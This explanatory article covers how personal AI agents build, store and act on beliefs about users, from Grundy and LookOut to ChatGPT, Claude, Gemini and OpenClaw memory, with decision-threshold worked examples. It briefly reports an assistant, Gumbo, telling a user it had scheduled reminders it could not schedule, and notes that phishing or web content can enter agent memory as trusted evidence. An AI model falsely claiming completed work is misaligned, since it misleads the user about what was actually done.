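# User models in personal agents: their effects on task performance and on the transparency of decisions

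## What a user model is and why a personal agent needs one

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time. It books, buys, filters messages and drafts replies, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The agent needs information about the user to act for them, and its user model is all the information about them, in any form, that it uses to make decisions. Researchers have built user models into software since the 1970s, long before language models, the text-generating systems that run most agents today.

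Suppose a user asks an agent to "book a table for Friday's dinner with a client". One user would want the quiet place near the office with the long wine list, another has a strict expenses limit, and a third eats no meat, so the right booking depends on who is asking. Now suppose the agent has handled a particular user's lunch orders for some months and believes, with confidence 0.8, that the user is vegetarian. If the agent's confidence is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the beliefs it holds at that level are true. There is still a one in five chance that the user eats meat and the agent narrows the choice of restaurants unnecessarily. The belief also concerns only the user, and the client may want meat.

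### Why a short request is not enough

Besides diet, the agent has to settle the hour, the number of seats, the part of town and the price, and most booking forms require the first two. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks built around gaps of this kind, set in a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps and 3,051 past events from the life of one invented user. A typical request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past reservations identify the restaurant, but the history can't establish tomorrow's hour or the size of the party, so the agent has to ask. The average task contained 2.87 choices that depended on the user, of which the history could settle 1.98 and only the user could settle the other 0.89.

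The best of the seven agents tested, running on Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent choices right. One wrong choice fails a task, so the agent fully succeeded on 47.7% of tasks. It could nearly always make a reservation, for example, but had more trouble making the one the user wanted. The test's design affected the exact figures. Human experts edited the invented history wherever it supported conflicting conclusions about the user, which makes inference easier than it would be from a real person's phone. For choices that only the user could settle, they picked answers that usually differed from the app's default setting, which makes guessing harder.

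Real requests have similar gaps. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. They kept the conversations in which a researcher reworded the request after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. In a third of those 176, the missing information included preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison. Because the study included only reworded requests, its results show what people leave out but not how often requests in general fall short.

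Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from benchmark questions and gave the trimmed versions to three agents. The agents often failed to detect the missing details, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. They filled the gaps with assumptions learned in training. The resulting reports covered less of what the full questions required, although their citations supported their claims about as well as before. An agent with no user model therefore acts on a guess about people in general, rather than being neutral towards its user.

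A system that only answers questions can guess more than one that acts, because the user can correct it. Asked about Friday's dinner, it can list five restaurants and mark the vegetarian ones, and the user supplies the missing information by picking. The junior researchers did much the same when they read a report, saw that it missed the point and asked again. An agent that books has to choose one restaurant itself, and the user may first learn of the choice from the confirmation. An agent can also leave a choice to the app's defaults. Ning and colleagues describe one that had to book a round trip without travel dates and kept the dates the app had already filled in. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point that once a system acts, information about the user shapes how it reads the request, what it retains, how it plans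 and what it does, as well as the tone of its replies.

### What belongs to the user model

Personalisation means behaving differently for different users given the same request. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, an agent picks its next action *a* from the situation *s* and its internal state *h*, using a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*). A personalised agent uses the policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* is its representation of the user's preferences. If *p* represented another user's preferences, the agent might make a different booking in response to the same request about Friday.

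Memory is what a system keeps from earlier interactions, whether or not it affects a decision. It overlaps with the user model, and people often treat the two as the same thing. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, distinguish them by role. A stored fact, in any format, becomes part of the user model when the system brings it into a decision, while a preference that the system stores but never retrieves remains only memory. They also note an intermediate case, in which the system retrieves a record and gives it to the language model but the outcome does not change. The fact that an agent had a belief available when it decided therefore does not prove that the belief affected the decision.

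A dinner order in *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between memory and a user model. The system's memory holds four things about a user: a bland diet, the address of the hospital where the user works late shifts, a partner's vegetarian preference and a request for oat milk on one past delivery. When the user orders dinner, the system passes on only the diet and the address. The partner's preference is in memory but not in the user model for this order. It should be in the model if the user later orders for the partner.

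A profile is a user model written in readable text or fields, such as "vegetarian, prefers to eat early". Many user models take other forms. Some systems compress a person's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model can use but the person cannot read.

### Stated or inferred, lasting or passing

The agent in the dinner example might hold its belief because the user once typed "I'm vegetarian", or because months of lunch orders contained no meat. Researchers call the first an explicit preference and the second an implicit one. Some systems store the two separately. The voice assistant described in *VISAGENT* (2026) keeps preferences that users state as generally applicable in one kind of record and patterns inferred from repeated choices in another. This is useful because the two kinds of preference go wrong in different ways. An agent could wrongly infer from meatless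 lunches that a user is vegetarian, when the user just likes the falafel place downstairs.

A statement is not automatically the better evidence, though, because people may misdescribe themselves or not yet have a preference to describe. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of how agents and users work together, people may withhold preferences, hold half-formed ones, or not know them until something in the interaction brings them out. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and treats a preference as something the user builds during the conversation, with the help of the agent's questions and examples. A user who has never taken a client to dinner may have no view on private rooms until the agent mentions that one is free, so the agent could not have found that preference in the user's history.

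The other division is between lasting traits and needs of the moment. Being vegetarian is usually a lasting trait, while wanting somewhere quiet this Friday because the contract is in trouble is a need of the moment. A larger user model helps little with such needs, as Ning and colleagues found when they varied how much of an invented user's history an agent could see. When one agent could see the 50 most relevant past events, its score on choices it could settle from the history rose from 35% to 63%, but its score on choices only the user could settle barely changed.

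A user's current request can also conflict with their usual preferences. If a user who always takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one before a special trip, the agent should follow the request. The same person can also want different things at work and at home. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which studies how people like their agents to deal with them, gives each user separate settings for work and personal life across 14 attributes, 28 settings in all, any of which may change over time. A client dinner falls under work, so tastes learned from the user's weekend takeaways are a poor guide for it.

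### From Grundy to language models

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) gave an early full treatment of the idea that a computer should treat its users as individuals. It begins with a librarian who is asked for books on China. The right books depend on whether the person asking is a small child, a student with a term paper, a tourist or a scholar, so the librarian forms a rough picture of the person before answering. Elaine Rich wrote a program called Grundy to recommend novels in the same way.

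A new user typed a few words of self-description, and any words Grundy recognized triggered stereotypes, which were bundles of typical traits, each with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. Grundy merged these into a record of the user that stored each trait's value, its rating and a justification, meaning the stereotypes or inferences it came from. In that format the dinner belief would read "diet: vegetarian, 800, lunch orders". To suggest a book, Grundy picked one prominent trait at random, gathered books that suited it and compared each with the whole record. It then used the record to decide which features of the best match to mention. If the user rejected the book, Grundy checked its reasons with the user one at a time, least certain first, until it found the wrong one.

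Rich watched 23 people use the program. They liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user model (72%), against 54 of 114 chosen at random (47%). Part of the difference may come from better descriptions rather than better choices, because for the random books Grundy also picked at random which features to describe. Nobody checked whether the readers enjoyed the books.

Ten years later, enough such systems existed to need a classification. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) traced much of the frustration of using computers to programs that do what people say instead of what they mean. Kass and Finin proposed modeling the user's goals, plans, preferences and knowledge to address this. They classified user models along five dimensions, extending three that Rich had proposed.

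| Dimension | The two ends | The belief that the user is vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | generic or individual | individual |
| Modifiability | fixed or changeable during a session | changeable, if the agent drops it when the user objects |
| Temporal extent | short term or long term | long term |
| Method of use | looked up as a fact, or run as a simulation of the user | looked up, when the agent filters restaurants by it |
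| Acquisition | explicit or implicit | implicit, from lunch orders |

In 1989, Kass and Finin adopted a definition under which a user model contains "explicit assumptions" about the user. This is narrower than the 2026 definition from Li and colleagues, which defines a user model by its role. Only the later definition covers assumptions that affect a decision without anyone having written them down, and this difference has become more important.

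The personal agent took shape at the MIT Media Laboratory. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) modelled their agents on a human assistant who is of little help at first and improves by watching the user. They built prototypes for email and calendars. The agent recorded what the user did in each situation, then predicted an action in a new situation from the most similar recorded ones and assigned the prediction a confidence level. It suggested the action if its confidence exceeded a "tell-me" threshold and acted without asking if its confidence exceeded a higher "do-it" threshold. The user set both thresholds for each kind of action and could require more confidence for actions that were hard to undo. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz later tied such thresholds to the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting.

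Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok also thought about what the user would understand. They took seriously an objection from Ben Shneiderman, a critic of autonomous interfaces, that people would feel they had lost control if an agent had sophisticated abilities from the start. Their agent could justify a suggestion by showing similar past cases in which the user had taken the same action, and its abilities grew slowly enough for the user to learn how it made decisions.

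All of these systems depended on hand-built categories. The email agent could compare messages only by features its programmers had chosen, such as the sender and the keywords in the subject line. When one of Rich's users described himself as "unconventional", Grundy did not recognize the word. Language models removed that limit because they can draw conclusions about a person from ordinary prose or from whatever is on a screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns screenshots into plain-language statements about the user. An agent can now conclude that someone is vegetarian from a remark in an email about a wedding menu, even if its designers never created a field for diet.

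The same change makes a personal agent less transparent, meaning that the user is less able to find out what the agent believes about them and how that belief affected a decision. Transparency was incomplete even in Grundy, which kept a justification for every trait. One of Rich's users, John, typed "jewish" among his self-descriptions, and Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and picked a novel for him on that basis. It told John that the book was liberal, but not that it had classed him as liberal too, or why. Rich could find the reason in Grundy's records. A language model may carry a similar assumption only in its internal activity, as a latent user model, without any such record.

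On Friday the user of the dinner agent receives a confirmation with a restaurant's name, a time and a number of seats. The restaurant is vegetarian. The agent may have chosen it for that reason, or because it was the closest place with a free table. The confirmation does not mention the belief at 0.8, which may have determined the choice and which the user would most want to check.

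## How an agent builds and stores its user model

An agent could form the belief in the dinner example by observing months of lunch orders on the user's screen. General User Models, the 2025 system that turns screenshots into statements about the user, works this way. Shaikh and colleagues describe it in enough detail to trace a belief from the first screenshot to storage.

### From a screenshot to a belief

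The software takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, transcribes what changed and describes what the user did over up to ten frames. Another component collects notifications, and developers can add any other source they can turn into text. Omar Shaikh, for example, added exercise logs and step counts from a phone. The system inferred, with confidence 0.6, that its user was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

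Before drawing any such conclusion, the system checks whether the user would want it to keep the observation. The check applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where a person shared it. The system retrieves what it has stored about how the user shares information. A language model then identifies what the observation discloses, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and decides whether to let it through. For example, it lets through a work email about a conference but blocks a bank password. Because the check relies on the user model, it has little information to use when the user is new.

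If the observation passes, the language model writes a reason, a statement about the user and a confidence rating, in that order. The reason gives the user something to check later, and language models generally do better when they write a reason first. The rating runs from 1 to 10, and the system rescales it to between 0 and 1. The prompt includes instructions to be cautious, since a program may be on the screen when the user has only glanced at it, and to reserve ratings of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence. Shaikh and colleagues could instead have computed confidence from the probabilities the language model assigns to its own words, but those tend to be too high.

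The language model also gives each statement a decay score, because "the user is eating ice cream" goes out of date faster than "the user is a PhD student". When the system searches its store, it reduces a statement's relevance *r* according to its age in days and its decay score α:

adjusted relevance = *r* × exp(−2 × α × age)

With a score of 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week. With a score of 1, it keeps 14% after a day. Old statements therefore rank lower in the search results, although their confidence stays the same. Shaikh and colleagues use the scale inconsistently. A high score means fast decay in this formula, but in an earlier example they give the maximum score of 1 to the lasting fact about the PhD student.

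The system uses each new statement as a query to search the statements it has already stored. It ranks the stored statements by shared words and recency, and lowers the rank of any that nearly repeat one already selected. The language model then compares the new statement with each selected one and labels the pair as the same, similar or unrelated. Depending on the label, the system discards the new statement, adds it to the store, or has the language model use it to revise the old one.

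Shaikh and colleagues give an example of an agent revising a stored belief about its user. The store held the statement "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new observation produced a second statement, also rated 6, that the user had messaged a recipe to a colleague during a meeting. The language model combined the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and rated it 10. The revision raised the confidence to the maximum and changed "periodically" to "regularly".

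In the dinner example, the first observation might be an order for falafel. Because the menu also had meat dishes, the language model could record that the user may prefer vegetarian lunches, with a confidence of 0.4. As more meatless orders came in, revisions could strengthen the belief to "the user is vegetarian" at 0.8. If the user then messaged a friend that Saturday's ribs were the best in town, the system should find the old belief, compare it with the message and either lower the confidence or narrow the belief to something like "the user eats vegetarian lunches on workdays". Shaikh and colleagues describe contrary evidence having this effect but do not give a worked example.

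The system may also miss the contradiction, because its first search matches words. A statement about ribs shares almost no words with a statement about being vegetarian, so the language model might never receive the two together. Developers could substitute a search by meaning, which would be more likely to connect them. If a revision reduces a belief's confidence to zero, the system keeps the belief on record so the user can see it, but leaves it out of search results by default.

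### What the evaluations measured

For the main test of accuracy, 18 people each exported the last 200 emails from their primary inbox and ran the system on them. Each then marked 30 statements about themselves as accurate or not, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. One reduced version processed each email separately and gave no confidence ratings. The other had no search, so it could revise only statements recent enough to fit in the language model's input. Participants also compared the versions' statements and picked the ones they preferred.

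| Version | Statements marked accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each email on its own | 74.41% | no ratings to score | 42.0% |
| Revision without search | 73.28% | 0.36 | 46.3% |
| Full system | 76.15% | 0.17 | 61.8% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to separate from chance, so these results don't support the claim in Shaikh and colleagues' introduction that every component is critical for accuracy. Search and revision did produce statements that people preferred, along with more trustworthy confidence ratings. The Brier score measures the ratings by the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better.

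A system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than the version without search. One that always gave 0.76 would score about 0.18, nearly as good as the full system. The full system's ratings were informative at the top of the scale, where participants marked every statement as accurate. Its lower ratings were mostly too cautious, and many statements with low ratings turned out to be true. The researchers picked statements from across the range of confidence, so only some of the full system's 180 statements had the highest rating. The 76.15% found in this sample may therefore differ from the share of true statements in a person's whole user model.

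An accurate statement is also not necessarily useful. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a system could score well on accuracy with remarks such as "the user is using their computer". One participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most adults. Another praised the system by suggesting that people use it instead of zodiac signs.

The same participants tested the privacy audit by flagging statements that violated their expectations, and they flagged 7 of the 180. One person was surprised to see friends named. Another found statements drawn from a phishing email, which the system had treated as evidence of the person's interests. The system had given those statements fairly high confidence ratings.

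Shaikh and colleagues then built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the system, and five people ran it on their own computers for five days. It watched silently for the first 24 hours. For the next four days it made suggestions, showing one only when the expected benefit outweighed the disruption, and carried out what it could. The participants marked 79% of a sample of its statements about them as accurate. The researchers call its confidence ratings calibrated, but their Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant rating of 0.5 would have scored. The errors again came from ratings that were too low.

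Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a plan for moving house that worked back from the moving date and took account of the budget and the roommate. Another, who liked planning trips, got a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a finished itinerary. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. Two of the five participants asked to keep using Gumbo.

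Both studies used small groups of similar people. The email study's 18 participants had a median age of 26, and 17 held a degree. Even within that group, accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 82%, given the margin of error. An ethics board limited the Gumbo study to five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of people the researchers knew. One said they would never have installed it for a stranger, so the study left out the people most likely to object. Nobody used a comparison assistant without a user model, so it is unclear how much of Gumbo's value came from knowing the user. The study also lasted only five days, which is too short to show what happens to a belief that takes months to form and may stop being true a year later.

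### What each form of storage loses

General User Models stores its conclusions about the user as sentences, along with the observations they are based on. Other systems store only the observations or only the conclusions, and some store nothing a person could read.

| Form | The vegetarian belief in that form | What is lost | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | the lunch orders themselves | nothing from the records, but the agent sees only what its search returns | yes, though there may be thousands and none states the belief |
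| Readable profile | "Vegetarian, prefers to eat early" | exceptions, dates and evidence, unless the writer includes them | yes |
| Typed fields or a graph | "diet: vegetarian", or a link from the user to "vegetarian" | anything without a matching field or type of link | yes, if the labels are clear |
| Learned vector | a list of numbers | the separate events and their wording | usually not |
| Changed weights | small changes to many of the language model's internal numbers | the events, and any boundary between this belief and everything else the model learned | no |

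Fields suit facts with a fixed format. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its older *USER template* had fields for the user's name, pronouns and timezone, but none for diet, which would have gone into the free-text notes. A graph stores facts as links between people and things, which helps when several people are involved. If the agent links "vegetarian" to the user's partner, it is less likely to apply the diet to the user.

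The last two forms, vectors and changed weights, store the user model without putting it into words, so the user has no written description to read. Xu and colleagues distinguish methods that describe a person from methods that learn which responses the person prefers. A system of the second type might learn to rank meatless restaurants first without storing anything about diet. It would serve a vegetarian and a fan of the falafel place equally well at lunch, but it could not tell either of them whether it had treated them as a vegetarian. A person can still read a vector if each number has a label, such as how much the user cares about price, but changed weights cannot be read this way. A developer who trains a language model further on someone's messages can find out what it learned about their diet only by testing its behavior, and cannot delete that one belief like a line of text.

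### What the commercial and open assistants do

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of separate items that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the company moved away from this design because the list missed what users mentioned in passing and its items went out of date. In 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from many past chats. An improved version became the basis of the whole memory system in 2026. Once a July trip is over, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If the user later asks for takeaway, ChatGPT should then suggest restaurants near home.

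ChatGPT can also draw on the user's written instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It looks for personal context only when that is likely to improve a response. For example, it may add a dietary preference to a web search for restaurants. The user can read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says this high-level summary may omit details. A belief about the user's diet could therefore narrow the search for Friday's restaurant without appearing in the summary.

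Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction with Claude. Its older memory, which a few business customers still have, was a summary of past chats that a background process rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the current version, which saves individual topics while the user is chatting. Claude can also search old chats when asked. Each project has a separate memory that other projects cannot use, which could stop Claude from applying tastes from one part of a user's life to another. The separation is only partial, because by default Claude may use a project's memory in ordinary chats.

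OpenAI's background process can detect patterns across chats that aren't obvious in any single chat, and it can revise a memory as time passes, without new input from the user. Claude organizes its memory by topic, with a separate place for each belief, and a deadline changed in one conversation is up to date in the next.

Claude does not store sensitive topics, including health and religious beliefs, unless the user turns on a setting that allows it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of what the setting adds. By default, Claude may therefore not retain the dietary facts that would make a wrong booking most harmful. A vegetarian diet kept for religious reasons might fall under the same rule.

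Gemini relies more on the records themselves. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a feature that searches a user's Google apps when a request comes in. If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini looks for the hotel booking and arrival time in their email, and for past restaurant reservations that suggest what they like. Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at its launch, could take in a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. A person's emails and photos often exceed that limit many times over, so the system has to select and condense them, which Google calls context packing. The feature is off until the user connects the apps.

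Google also stores some information about users in advance. Users can type in facts for Gemini to keep, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains, and a setting that is on by default retains key details from past chats. When Gemini infers something from a user's email, the inference may exist only while it composes one answer. On Monday, it could infer from receipts that the user is vegetarian, then fail to find the same receipts on Friday. Between those days, the user would have no stored inference to check.

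OpenClaw keeps everything it remembers in plain text files on the user's machine. Its *Memory overview* describes daily notes, a file of lasting facts and decisions, and a file called USER.md for the user's preferences, relationships and current projects. The agent adds to the daily notes as it works, and a scheduled background process called dreaming moves selected material into the long-term file. The developers promise "no hidden state". That promise covers what the software saves between sessions, but not what the language model infers about the user while reading a message.

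OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* recommends a separate preferences file because language models often stop applying a preference after a few turns, even when it is still in their context, and restating it as an instruction helps. The agent therefore writes "Prefer vegetarian restaurants" rather than "the user ordered falafel on Tuesday". Before moving a note into long-term memory, the background process checks how often the agent has recalled it, for how many different requests and on how many days. It also checks a label that records whether the note came from the owner, the agent's own work for the owner, an outside source or the software. Material from outside sources cannot enter long-term memory, no matter how often the agent recalls it.

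### Moving memories between assistants

In March 2026, Google released a tool that lets people transfer memories stored by rival assistants to Gemini (*Make the switch*, 2026). The user copies a prompt from Gemini, pastes it into the other assistant, and pastes the answer into Gemini. The user can also upload exported chats as a compressed file of up to 5 GB (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The tool is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

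The first route transfers a description of the user that one language model wrote and another then interprets. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) examines the text pasted in Google's demonstration, titled "User Onboarding Memory Log", and observes that such a log collects asides from months of chats and contains more of a system's interpretations than of what the user said. If the old assistant inferred from lunch orders, with a confidence of 0.8, that the user was vegetarian, the log may state this as fact. Uploading the chats preserves more of the evidence, but only the evidence that was in the chats, and Gemini has to interpret it again.

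### Where errors enter

Many errors start when an agent takes a record at face value. Venkatachary reports that Gemini often treats a confirmation email as proof that something happened. It might recommend the next book in a series to someone who returned the first one the day after buying it. In the email study, General User Models put too much weight on a recent purchase for some participants. A rule that requires repeated evidence would prevent some of these errors, but repetition can mislead too. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when they go because their son plays.

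The evidence an agent collects may also reflect someone other than the user. A person who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday may start receiving concert suggestions, and a household that shares a YouTube account mixes its members' tastes. According to OpenClaw's *User model*, when several people use one OpenClaw installation, each conversation follows one person's preferences, usually those of its assigned owner, even if someone else sends the latest message. If a colleague joined the user's conversation to book Friday's dinner, the agent would still apply the user's dietary preferences.

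Other beliefs start out true but become outdated. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may not learn of a divorce and could suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Telling the agent about a change does not always help. Someone who has said that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. An older version of OpenClaw's *User model* cites a test called HorizonBench, in which systems often chose a preference the user had since changed. At that time, OpenClaw kept the old preference beside the new one, with dates and a note that the old one no longer applied. It now overwrites the old preference and keeps the history in the daily notes. This makes the agent less likely to follow an outdated preference, but the user can no longer see from the preferences file whether or when a preference changed.

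Origin labels also have limits. They would have helped with the phishing email, because OpenClaw would have marked it as coming from outside. But *Memory architecture* acknowledges that when the owner asks the agent to look something up on the web, the software trusts what the agent writes about the results as much as it trusts the owner's request. A claim from outside can then be treated as if the owner had supplied it.

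An agent's beliefs about a user also lose their context when the user deletes the conversations behind them. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it. A user who deletes a chat about a month of vegetarian cooking may be left with a memory that they are vegetarian, and no conversation to show that it was only for a month. If they then import that memory into Gemini, two companies store it, and correcting one copy does not correct the other.

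## How beliefs about the user decide whether the agent acts, asks or waits

When the dinner agent receives the request for Friday's table, it has to decide how to use its belief, held at 0.8, that its user is vegetarian. In the personalized policy that Xu and colleagues define, the agent chooses its next action based partly on its estimate of the user's preferences, then uses the outcome to refine that estimate. If the user keeps Friday's booking without complaint, for example, the agent may count this as evidence that the user is vegetarian, even if the user never looked at the menu.

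The policy doesn't specify how sure the agent has to be before it acts. Horvitz proposed a rule for this in 1999, and current systems still use it.

### The threshold for acting

Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something in response. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in a draft appointment for them to correct.

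To choose between acting and doing nothing, an agent has to consider four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Let correctly doing nothing have a utility of 0. Let *B* be the benefit of a right action, *F* the cost of a wrong one, and *M* the cost of doing nothing when the user wanted the action. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, the expected utilities are:

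acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F*

waiting: −*pM*

Acting is better when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p*(*B* + *F* + *M*) > *F*, so the agent should act when

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*)

In the dinner example, suppose that booking a vegetarian restaurant is right if the user is vegetarian and wrong otherwise. A right booking is a gain of 4, and failing to make it is a loss of 1, because somebody else may take the table. If the booking is refundable, a wrong booking is a loss of 5, mostly from the trouble of canceling and finding another place. The threshold is then 5/10, or 0.5, so an agent that is 0.8 confident that the user is vegetarian makes the booking. If the restaurant keeps a large deposit, a wrong booking is a loss of 45. The threshold rises to 45/50, or 0.9, and the same agent does not book.

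In this example, the agent uses 0.8, the probability that the user is vegetarian, but the rule is based on the probability that the user wants this booking. The second probability could be much lower, because a vegetarian might well prefer a restaurant that also serves meat for the client. An agent that confuses the two will act too often.

The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the agent fails to help, which lowers it. LookOut could do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A dinner agent could send a shortlist, or hold a table without paying the deposit.

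Shaikh and colleagues built the same rule into Gumbo, using a language model to estimate the probability that the user would value a suggestion, the suggestion's benefit and the two costs. Gumbo still made too many suggestions, because it applied the rule to each one separately and the tenth suggestion in a minute is more annoying than the first. The researchers therefore limited it to one a minute. They also restricted what Gumbo could do without permission. It could look for a place to rent a suit but not order one, because the user might be unable to undo the order. This amounts to setting *F* so high that no level of confidence would justify acting.

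### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz's rule has two thresholds when the agent can also ask. The agent waits when the probability *p* that the user wants the booking is low, asks when it is in the middle and acts when it is high. Suppose the user's answer is decisive, and let *q* be the utility lost to the time and attention a question takes. The agent books and gains *B* if the user says yes, and otherwise doesn't book and gains nothing, so the expected utility of asking is *pB* − *q*.

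Acting brings the same expected benefit as asking, *pB*, but risks a mistake, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Asking is better than acting when *q* is below (1 − *p*)*F*, and better than waiting when *q* is below *p*(*B* + *M*). For the refundable booking, the first limit is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the agent should ask only if *q* is below 1. For the non-refundable booking, the first limit is 9, but the agent wouldn't make that booking without asking, so it should ask only if *q* is below the second limit, 0.8 × 5 = 4.

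With a question that costs 2, the expected utilities are:

| Booking | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable (*F* = 5) | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | Act |
| Non-refundable (*F* = 45) | −5.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | Ask |

Decision theorists call the limits of 1 and 4 the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a decision from knowing the answer first. The real values are probably somewhat higher, since after a "no" the agent could book a different restaurant instead of giving up.

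*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that estimates this quantity. A language model simulates the user's possible answers to a question and re-estimates what the user wants after each one. The agent asks the best question if its value outweighs the burden of asking. A common alternative is to keep asking until confidence passes a fixed threshold, but this doesn't account for the stakes. The dinner agent would make both bookings at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.95.

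The tests varied the stakes and the penalty for asking a question. In a pair of guessing games, identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. In another test, the agent saw five of a person's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the person would pick, but it could ask first. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

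An answer can also be useful after the current task. If a question burdens the user by 2 units and its answer is worth 1 unit per refundable booking, asking isn't worthwhile for one booking, but it breaks even on the second and gives a net benefit on the third. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), which tested agents on sequences of 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answer. An agent that considered only the current task learned 10 of 198 such preferences, while one that counted later tasks learned 80% of them, though it asked more than was ideal. Reuse is a stronger reason to ask about diet than about whether the user wants a quiet table this Friday, because the answer about the table applies to only one dinner.

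### When the agent's numbers are wrong

All of these calculations depend on *p*. Suppose the agent is overconfident and only 40% of the beliefs it holds with probability 0.8 are true. It still calculates an expected utility of 2.2 for the refundable booking, so it books. The actual expected utility is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4, which is worse for the user than the −0.4 expected from waiting.

Too little confidence can do more harm than too much. If the agent holds a belief at 0.4 that is true 80% of the time, and can't ask, it will wait and get −0.8 where booking would have brought 2.2. It loses 3 by waiting, compared with 1 from the overconfident booking. Gumbo's confidence ratings were mostly too low, so its users may have missed more good suggestions than they received bad ones. With a non-refundable deposit, overconfidence does more harm. An agent that holds a belief at 0.95 that is true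 80% of the time will book and get −5.8 where waiting would have brought −0.8.

The agent's values for *B*, *F* and *M*, like its value for *p*, depend on what it believes about the user. Losing a deposit matters more to someone who pays personally than to someone whose employer pays. If the agent is right to be 80% sure but wrongly assumes that this user would hardly notice the lost deposit, it will make the non-refundable booking. Better calibration of the vegetarian belief would not prevent this mistake.

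Gumbo derives both the probability and the costs from the same stored statements about the user. Earlier systems couldn't do anything until somebody supplied the costs, and Gumbo removes that step. But one misreading can distort all these numbers in favor of the same decision. For example, an assistant misled by the phishing email in the email study could conclude both that the person wanted the offer and that they would be sorry to miss it, which would raise *p* and lower the threshold. LookOut let users enter the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly. This takes more effort, but users know what the settings are.

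Users also differ in how much they mind being asked questions, and agents are not yet good at learning this. *Why Bother Me Again?* tested whether four memory systems helped an agent learn how each of four users wanted it to interact with them. The systems that searched past records did no better than an agent with no memory. Sometimes they had stored the right preference but failed to retrieve it when the agent needed it. A system that kept its memory in files did better, but it also applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. Even agents that received the correct preference had trouble departing from the language model's usual way of interacting.

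Developers who leave the whole decision to a language model face a further problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models questions they could decline to answer and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly failed to use it and kept answering at high penalties when their confidence ratings implied that they should decline. A language model might likewise make a booking despite having information that the deposit is non-refundable. Gumbo avoids part of this problem by getting only the estimates from the language model and then applying the formula to them.

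### Learning what the user wants

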